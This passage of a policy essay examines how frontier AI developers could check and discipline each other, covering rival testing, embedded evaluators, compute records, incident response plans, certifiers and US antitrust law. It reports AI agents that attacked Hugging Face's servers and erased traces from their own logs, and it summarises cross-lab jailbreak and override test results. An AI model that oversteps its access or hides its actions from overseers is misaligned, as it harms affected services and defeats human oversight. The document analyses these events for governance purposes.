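|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Anyone | The same day, if a company rewrites a rule; much later, if it quietly ignores one |
| Behaviour of released models | Anyone with an account, including rivals | Days to months after release |
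| Models that a company uses only internally | Its staff, and any outsiders it lets in | Months, or never |
| Pace of training | Its staff, and partly its cloud provider | Weeks, if the provider shares its records |
| Content of training | Its staff | Perhaps never |

These timings are rough estimates, but an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of the delay for internal models. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026), OpenAI noticed signs of abnormal activity among its agents in May. One agent got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in about ten days later. Outside investigators published its full extent on 26 August, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged the signs from May. The public waited about three months for a reasonably complete account. In the meantime,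 OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered the agent.

### When rivals test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models with two of Anthropic's. A version of Claude without the usual refusals played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the results.

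They found no model "egregiously misaligned", and OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, helping simulated users plan attacks on dams and sporting events, usually after a simple request. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments for a 68-year-old widow who had said that volatility worried her. Its plan would have roughly tripled the adviser's fees.

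OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at following their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. On questions that tested whether they would make up facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. In one test, Claude Opus 4 recognised an attempt to make it reveal a password, but printed the password while explaining that it would not be tricked.

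The exercise exposed few trade secrets, because each company used the other's models through the same interface as paying customers. But this also meant that Bowman and colleagues could not run tests that required the models' private reasoning, where a model might reveal a plan to deceive its developer.

The results also came too late to affect any release. The companies tested models already on sale and published their findings on 27 August, several weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5.

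The scores were hard to compare, too. People attacking OpenAI's models had written some of OpenAI's test prompts, so the prompts targeted those models' weaknesses and may have missed Claude's. OpenAI's automatic grader also graded some of Claude's answers incorrectly. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. If a bad score carried a penalty, they would need a neutral party to settle disputes over scores.

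### Musk's proposal

In July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that AI developers give rivals a week or two of early access to test their models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would go further than the Frontier Model Forum, whose members don't share unreleased models.

Musk repeated the idea at a conference in September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to take part, but that his rivals had not agreed. Each company would run its own tests on the others' models, looking for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons. If a developer ignored a serious flaw, its rivals could make it public. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) adds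 that he expected the risk of lawsuits or prosecution to make companies reluctant to ignore such warnings. The government would step in only if a company still did nothing.

Musk's main argument is that developers overlook their own mistakes. Suppose a company's tests miss 40 per cent of serious flaws, and each of three rivals would miss half of those. All four companies would then miss only 5 per cent of serious flaws if the rivals' tests are independent, but 20 per cent if the rivals use similar tests and miss the same flaws.

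A tester could abuse its access to copy a rival's model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Li Jia's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* reports that Musk would deter this by auditing the testers' activity logs. Musk also wants companies to publish their testing tools. That would help smaller developers, but a company could then train its model to pass the published tests, which worries Musk too. Testers would therefore need to keep some questions secret.

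Two weeks of testing a finished product would reveal little to rivals about how a company used its models internally in the months before, when the most serious known incident happened.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone needs access inside a company to check its internal models. Dario Amodei suggested in his September essay that developers could agree to let "embedded evaluators" verify their safety practices. An evaluator with standing access can inspect logs and unreleased models without waiting for an invitation.

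The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests how much outside evaluators could find if developers gave them inside access. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had set up an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. Some tried to erase traces from their own activity logs. No rival testing the model from outside could have discovered this. But METR and Redwood published their findings more than six weeks after the attack, and evaluators already inside OpenAI might have raised the alarm in May.

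Embedded evaluators could also learn what a company plans to build and which research methods work. The agreement could allow them to tell other members only the answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the company completed the required tests before its staff began using a new model. Rivals would then learn of a breach without learning how the model works. The evaluators would also need protection from dismissal by the company they inspect.

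Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that everyone at the frontier accepts third-party testing. Developers agree less about making it compulsory. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York politician Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Anthropic seems more willing to go first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its share prospectus, concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators whether or not others do, but will adopt the other measures for slowing down only if the whole industry does.

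### Incident reports

Incident reports are cheaper than resident evaluators, and a company can leave out the technical details most useful to rivals, though a report may still reveal that an unreleased model has a new ability. This approach also depends on the company reporting honestly. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for making serious incidents public.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company 4 units in lost business, while hiding it costs 10 units if somebody finds out. The company does better by hiding it unless the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent. Evaluators embedded in the company would make its incident reports more honest, because the company would expect them to find the incident anyway.

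### Records of computing use

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, which is hard to hide from whoever supplies it. A cloud provider records how many chips a customer uses and for how long. These records could show whether a developer was keeping to a limit on the size of its training runs.

Reports on training runs would have to arrive quickly. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. If an agreement limited a training run to 100 million chip-hours, Colossus 1 could reach the limit in about 19 days, so a monthly report might arrive after the run had finished.

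Totals of chip use reveal little about how a model works, but rivals could use them to estimate when the next one is due. The totals also don't show what the chips were used for. Answering millions of customers' questions takes many chips, so a developer could disguise a training run as ordinary business. Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, run their own data centres, so an outsider would have to check their records.

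A fixed limit on computing also becomes less effective as training methods improve. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement in efficiency at about 400 per cent a year. At that rate, a developer could do with 20 million chip-hours next year what takes 100 million today, so the limit would have to fall by four-fifths to have the same effect.

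Equipment built into the chips could in principle examine the computations themselves. Ball objects that this would create a security weakness in every frontier AI chip, and at worst would let the government watch all the computing done on them. Chinese hackers have already exploited a similar weakness, getting into American telephone networks with the help of access points that the law required for police wiretaps. Reporting only the total amount of computing used avoids this danger, and is probably the most that rivals would accept from each other.

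### Deciding on a response beforehand

Discovering a problem is of little use if developers have no plan for responding to it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how companies would respond together if prevention failed. No policy Mengesha examined has a clear plan for, say, a model that copies itself onto outside computers but does not become more capable.

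He proposes three remedies, borrowed from nuclear safety, public health and the protection of infrastructure:

- Companies commit in advance to notify each other and to act when particular things happen.
- They agree on common procedures and terms, as nuclear operators do with an international scale for classifying accidents.
- They keep a permanent forum where they can share information and plan a response. (Musk's suggestion in July of a call every few weeks would be a modest start.)

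Mengesha would combine these in a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of essential services would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

Such a comparison could reveal conflicts that nobody would notice otherwise. If a model escaped, its developer might plan to keep the affected machines running so its engineers could study them, while the cloud provider planned to shut them down at once. The comparison could also reveal needs nobody had planned for. During the July attack, safeguards prevented Hugging Face from analysing what was happening, and it had to use GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to contain the agents. With a plan, Hugging Face could have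 arranged access to a suitable American model beforehand.

Preparing for an emergency costs each company money but benefits everybody, so Mengesha expects free riding. His registry would reward good plans with lighter regulation, public computing time or access to government contracts. Companies might also post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act as promised.

Mengesha accepts that without enforcement nothing can guarantee compliance, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This argument is more convincing for responding to an incident than for preventing one. Once a dangerous model has escaped, the developers all want to stop it and mainly need to know who will do what. Before that, each is tempted to save money by relying on the others. Companies might also file impressive plans that they could not carry out, which is why he recommends regular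 exercises.

### Private certifiers that compete

Ball wants private organisations to do most of the checking, under government supervision. A government commission would license several certifiers, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose one or stay out. The certifier would audit its clients once a year and could withdraw certification from any that broke its rules.

In return, certified developers would be safe from most lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. The protection would not apply if a developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball prefers several certifiers to one regulator because they could try different methods and competition would discourage needless paperwork.

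Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke a certifier's licence if it found that the certifier had ignored breaches. Every company with that certifier would then lose its legal protection, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer 3 units a year, and losing protection would cost it 50. Using that certifier loses the developer money on average if the chance of the commission revoking the certifier's licence is above 6 per cent a year, and saves it money if the chance is lower. The safeguard therefore depends on whether developers believe the commission would act. The commission might hesitate if one certifier had approved most of the leading companies, because revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits.

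Ball also proposes that the commission review each certifier regularly before renewing its licence, and that certifiers be required to show they are independent of the industry. He suggests limiting how many of their staff come from AI companies, or making those staff sell their shares.

The plan has two gaps. A yearly audit is slow when developers release new models every few months. The protection from lawsuits, which is the plan's main reward, covers only misuse by other people, so a developer would remain liable for an attack by its own internal agents. That is fair to the victims, but it leaves developers with little extra reason to let certifiers examine internal models, which are the hardest to check.

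### Penalties that developers could impose

Without help from a government, developers can punish each other mostly by withholding things.

| Penalty | What the offender loses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers, recruits and investors, if they care about the breach | Outsiders need evidence they can check |
| No shared threat information | Early warnings about misuse and security flaws | Its models become easier to misuse |
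| Refusal of agent traffic | Its agents' access to the other developers' services | Ordinary customers suffer too |
| No access to rivals' models | Useful tools, and a way to compare its own models | It can use its own models instead |

Publicity is the easiest of these to use, because a developer can act alone. It worked quickly against the certificate authority eMudhra, but in that case anyone could confirm that the keys were weak. An accusation about a rival's internal model would be much harder to prove, and readers would suspect the accuser's motives. A finding from an independent evaluator would be more credible.

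Withholding threat information is a poor penalty for a safety breach. If a careless developer doesn't hear about a new trick for getting past safeguards, criminals can keep using it on that developer's models, and the victims may be people who have never used those models.

Developers could also refuse requests from the offender's AI agents, much as a Mastodon server can reject another server's posts. If Anthropic refused requests from OpenAI's agents, for example, a ChatGPT user's agent could not fetch a file from Claude. The penalty would be mild unless other companies joined in, because most of the calendars, shops and booking systems that agents need don't belong to AI developers.

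*WIRED* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off its rival OpenAI's access to Claude through the interface that programmers use. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and for comparing models' performance.

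This was a commercial dispute, so it is only indirect evidence of how developers would punish a safety breach. It does show that one developer can cut a link with another quickly and without anyone's permission, but also that the other may lose little, since OpenAI launched GPT-5 within days. The exception for safety tests is worth copying because it lets developers punish each other commercially without giving up the checks that protect everyone. The companies still published the results of their joint exercise later that month.

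### Could cloud and chip suppliers act as browser makers do?

By refusing to serve a reckless developer, a computing supplier could hurt it far more than a rival could, because developers need computing but can do without each other's models. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, whose certificates they can reject.

In May 2026 SpaceX leased the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, and Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contained this condition. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

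The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk later said the lease was for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. In July he wrote that he could "kill" Anthropic but would never cut it off (Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026)). That promise is reassuring for Anthropic's customers, but it makes his power to cut Anthropic off useless as a deterrent.

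The suppliers also have too much at stake to be impartial. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion in deals running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. It will also spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has backed OpenAI. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г.* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in late 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

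A supplier that earns this much from a developer, or owns part of it, has a strong reason to overlook a breach, and may also have a reason to invent one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the major cloud providers compete with Anthropic through their own models, and that Anthropic warned investors the providers might favour those models when allocating computing capacity. Browser makers have much less reason to do either, because most of them earn nothing from certificates.

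A refusal by one supplier would also have less effect than a refusal by one browser. A certificate that fails in Chrome is almost worthless, but a developer that loses one data centre can keep using its others. Several suppliers would have to refuse together to stop the developer, which raises legal questions. Nvidia supplies chips to most of the industry, but if it stopped selling to a developer, the chips already installed would keep working. Google could punish other developers through its cloud business, but no outside cloud provider could do the same to Google.

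Suppliers could still play a smaller part. A contract could let a cloud provider refuse new capacity to a developer after an independent evaluator confirmed a breach defined in the contract. The developer could keep serving its existing customers, just as most websites could keep their Entrust certificates until they expired, but would find it harder to train its next model. Because the evaluator would decide whether a breach had occurred, the provider would have less room to protect a developer it had invested in or harm one it competed with.

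## Does competition law let rivals set common rules and shut others out?

If several cloud providers agreed to stop serving a reckless AI developer, the developer could sue them. American competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals, even those made for a good cause, much more than it restricts a company acting alone. Members of a federation therefore need to know which rules they can lawfully adopt together and which penalties each would have to impose alone.

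### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints.

The ban in section 1 applies only if separate companies have agreed on something, though an informal understanding can be enough. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model falls outside section 1 as long as Anthropic made it alone.

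Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright because such agreements are almost never harmless. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. If two developers agreed to charge at least $30 a month for their chatbots, they could not defend themselves by showing that $30 was a fair price.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effect on competition, under what lawyers call the rule of reason. Whoever sues must show that the agreement does harm, perhaps by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by letting them make something neither could make alone.

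A developer that loses a private antitrust suit can owe the plaintiff three times the damage suffered, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes.

### Why safety may not be an excuse

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

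The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 without asking whether it was true. It held that the rule of reason does not support "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress can exempt an industry if competition there is too dangerous.

The engineers could still agree on how to build a safe bridge, but they could not suppress bidding on the grounds that clients would choose badly. An agreement among AI developers to delay their releases is uncomfortably similar to the ban on bidding, because its whole purpose is to relieve the competitive pressure to release quickly.

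Developers would have a better defence if the delay produced something their customers wanted, such as more reliable models, which a court could count as a benefit to competition. But a delay that keeps a model from helping terrorists make a weapon mainly protects people who are not the developers' customers, and that kind of benefit is hard to count under the rule of reason.

### Cutting off a company together

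In the 1930s the dress designers of the Fashion Originators' Guild ran a nearly complete federation to stop shops from selling cheap copies of their designs. The guild inspected shops, held hearings on disputed dresses and fined members that broke its rules. Its members refused to supply any shop that sold copies.

The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941. It held that the designers had no right to band together to punish copying, even if copying had been illegal. The justices objected that the guild was acting as a private government for its trade.

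A later case is more favourable to federations. About 100 office-supply shops in the American north-west bought their stock through a cooperative, which expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts should not treat such an expulsion as automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that companies need to compete.

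A group that only swaps safety advice could probably expel a developer without failing this test, since the developer could still sell its models. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft jointly refused to rent it chips, they would probably fail the test. Each could normally refuse on its own, because a company may choose its customers unless it turns them away to gain or protect a monopoly. Browser makers reduce this legal risk by deciding separately whether to stop trusting a certificate authority.

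The strongest penalties therefore carry the most legal risk. A cloud provider could write its own contract clause about dangerous developers, but if all the providers adopted the same clause soon after a meeting, a court might infer that they had agreed on it.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The risk ratings below are judgements, because no court has ruled on a safety agreement between frontier developers.

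| What developers do together | What a court would probably do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and weaknesses | Weigh the effect on competition | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Use common safety tests | Weigh the effect on competition | Low if each decides what to do with the results; higher if a failure keeps a rival off the market |
| Agree to delay releases | Possibly condemn the agreement outright | High |
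| Refuse to deal with a non-member | Possibly condemn the refusal outright, especially if the outsider needs what they supply | High |

AI developers have a good precedent for sharing warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, announced that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks. An analysis on Mondaq treats that statement as a model for AI, but cautions that it does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates.

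When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each company still decided for itself what to release. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes developers that agree to slow down from developers that fund safety research together but set their own timetables. Describing their work as joint research protects developers only if they do in fact set their timetables independently.

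### Does antitrust law really hold developers back?

Chinese developers have been copying American models by training their own on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. According to a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges. A campaign that targets several companies would be easier to spot if those companies compared suspicious accounts.

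Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". The article adds that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers call their counterparts at a rival. Getting an advance opinion from the government often takes months.

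This evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole speaks for the companies, and the article was written by people who helped with a bill to protect them. A list of fraudulent accounts also closely resembles the information that the agencies approved of in 2014. Lawyers' caution may be more of an obstacle than the law itself, though it can stop a phone call between companies just as effectively.

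The agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object to collaborations. But the main zone covered only companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, so it would have been little use to the leading AI developers acting together.

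The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into replacing the guidelines and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing by July. In September the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

### The argument over a waiver

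Dario Amodei brought the question to wider attention with his September essay. His first proposal, embedded evaluators, needs no agreement between rivals. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to set common checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass specific safety checks before its developer could take it further. He acknowledged that some coordination would be "legally challenging", and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

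PYMNTS describes his request as a narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Officials were unenthusiastic. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, meaning it would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.

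Their predecessors in the Biden administration largely agreed. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

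In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals that slow down for safety need special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber's report, says that most of them opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason for agencies and courts not to trade off competition against safety at all.

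Critics of an exemption are convincing on sharing warnings and running common tests, but less so on agreed delays. Kanter said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, but each developer in a race may want to wait and be unable to do so alone without falling behind. If an agreed wait is worth having, the engineers' case suggests that Congress would have to allow it.

Guidance also gives companies less protection than a law does. It describes what the agencies intend to do, and a court may find it persuasive. But it cannot stop state governments or private plaintiffs from suing, as some plaintiffs already have. In cybersecurity, companies remained nervous after the 2014 statement, and Congress passed a law protecting them the following year.

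### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate. It lists six kinds of danger, including help with making weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over an AI system. The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with these dangers. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, provided they told the Justice Department beforehand.

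The list includes AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers, so the bill could cover Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

The protection has limits. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other significant purpose. That could be hard to prove for a developer that was behind and used an agreed delay to catch up. Even if the companies proved their case, a court could stop them if the government showed that their agreement was likely to increase the danger overall.

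The bill is less clear about boycotts. Schiff's office lists them among the things that stay illegal, but the text rules them out only in the clause on sharing information, not in the clause on delays. Cloud providers that jointly refused to serve a reckless developer might argue that they were "limiting" the training of dangerous AI, as the bill allows. A court might well reject that reading, so they would be unwise to rely on it.

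The sponsors had already submitted a narrower version on 13 July as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It protected the exchange of information about a joint delay but did not mention the agreement to delay. Representative Bob Latta had offered similar wording in the House in June. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

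The defence bill may not pass. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version because of the war in Iran. By mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026). In early December Defense Daily described support for the bill as "tenuous". It is unclear whether the negotiators have kept the AI exemption. If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

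### The European Union

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it makes a general exception for those that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. An agreement to delay for safety reasons therefore has a somewhat clearer route to approval than under American law, though the companies would have to prove that it meets all four conditions.

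In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed on a maximum level of safety, but they would have a better case if they agreed on a minimum that any member could exceed.

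### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Ferguson's worry about moat-digging arises partly because the same compliance costs take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If the tests, audits and paperwork for a new model cost $20 million, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

Rules can also suit one kind of company better than another. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block abusive customers, but one that publishes open weights can do neither once people have downloaded the model. If companies that keep their weights private wrote a rule requiring everyone to monitor use, they would effectively ban their open-weights rivals.

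Exempting these rivals would leave a serious gap. If five large developers held back a dangerous capability for 90 days and an exempt start-up released it in the first week, criminals would use the start-up's model. Open-weights models are also not far behind the best private models. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that they trailed by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

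Legal uncertainty favours large companies too. They can pay lawyers to examine each exchange with a rival, while a start-up may find it easier to avoid talking to rivals at all. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. A clear law could help small developers more than large ones if it also let them join the group.

A club that rewards its members creates another legal difficulty, because the more a company needs the club's benefits to compete, the stronger its case if the members shut it out. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, members scanned important infrastructure for security flaws with Mythos Preview, a model that outsiders could not use. AI Central reports that an article on the competition site *ProMarket* argued that this arrangement might break section 1.

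### Keeping the door open to newcomers

Open membership is the simplest remedy. Any developer that met published conditions could join and would pay fees in proportion to its revenue. But with open membership, one side can recruit enough new members to win a vote. In 1980 an American fire-safety association that anyone could join was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later refused to protect the company behind the plan from an antitrust claim. A federation could guard against this by requiring separate majorities from different groups, as the CA/Browser Forum does with certificate authorities and browser makers.

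Thresholds based on capability would address the gap that exemptions create, because duties would depend on what a model can do, however small the company that made it. A cheap screening test could identify the few models that need expensive tests, so most start-ups would pay little. The FRONTIER Act, the safety bill before Congress, takes a similar approach. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would place the heaviest duties on companies that train the most capable systems and the lightest on those that only use other companies' models.

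Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and AI Central warns that a company which helps choose it can influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. This has happened with other safety codes. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, the leading American maker of a boiler safety device, lost an important customer to a newcomer called Hydrolevel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted a professional engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman replied with a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

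Giving outsiders seats on the board would make this harder, particularly if they held a majority, as they would have under Demis Hassabis's original plan for a standards body. But Hydrolevel's trouble began in a technical committee that few outsiders would have noticed, so a federation would also need to keep a company's employees out of any decision about that company's rivals.

Published reasons would give a rejected or expelled developer something to challenge. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas broker and refused to tell him why. Although federal law let the exchange discipline its members, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1963 because the exchange had given him no chance to answer the accusations against him.

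The Schiff–Banks bill, by contrast, would require the government to keep the companies' notice of a joint delay secret, so a start-up harmed by the delay might never learn what danger the companies had cited. Some secrecy is sensible when a notice describes how to misuse a model. Developers could remove those details and publish the rest, including how long the delay will last and what would end it.

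## Where does the comparison with digital goods break down?

Federation is cheap on the internet partly because software and posts cost almost nothing to copy. People who dislike how others run a project can take the code and carry on separately. AI models are files too, so AI developers might seem to have the same freedom.

### Five properties of digital goods

*Digital Goods and the New Economy* (Quah, 2003) defines a digital good as a string of 0s and 1s that has economic value, such as software, a recording, a blueprint or a mathematical theorem. It lists five properties that these goods share.

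| Property | Meaning | Effect on federation and forking |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rival | One person's use leaves the good just as useful to everyone else | A group that forks a program takes nothing from the people who stay |
| Infinitely expansible | Anyone can make any number of copies, at once and at no cost | Every server can run the same software |
| Discrete | Half a program is useless, so somebody must pay for a complete first copy | None for a group that copies an existing program; a heavy cost for one that needs a new one |
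| Aspatial | The good is not tied to a place | Members can join from anywhere |
| Recombinant | People can merge goods into new ones with features the originals lacked | A fork can borrow improvements from the original |

The first two properties are easy to confuse. A live opera performance is non-rival because two people can enjoy it without spoiling it for each other, but nobody can copy it.

The trouble comes from discreteness. If anyone may copy a good for free, competition pushes its price towards zero, and no company has a commercial reason to pay for the first copy. Quah's example is a new medicine, which may cost billions to develop and very little to reproduce. Patents and encryption deal with this by restricting who can use a good. Frontier developers mostly do so by keeping their models' weights secret.

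### Copying a model is easier than building the next one

The weights of a trained model have all five properties, but the chips, electricity and skilled staff needed to train its successor are rival goods. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic has told investors its customers want more computing than it can supply. A chip it uses for training therefore can't be used to serve them.

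*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. But developers spend far more finding out what to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
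|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

Spending has grown quickly since then. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's total computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, and the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. In a study of earlier models, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 per cent of development costs to research staff and 2 to 6 per cent to energy.

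A single training run can still be fairly cheap. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). By Denain and Wu's method, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $187 million: a chip capable of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, working at 30 per cent of capacity, would need about 94 million hours at $2 an hour. A well-funded rival could afford that, but it would also need to know which run to do.

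A company that forks an open-weights model keeps all its current capabilities and can run it on its own machines, adapt it and remove its safeguards. But the company usually lacks the training data and the records of failed experiments, and it has no claim on the original developer's next model. When programmers left OpenOffice to start LibreOffice, they took the full source code. Few open models come with an equivalent. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports a May 2026 survey in which none of 40 models with available weights met the standard for open source AI.

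Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes that people who hold a model's weights can use it but not improve on it. This is roughly true of general ability, but further training can make a model better at a particular job.

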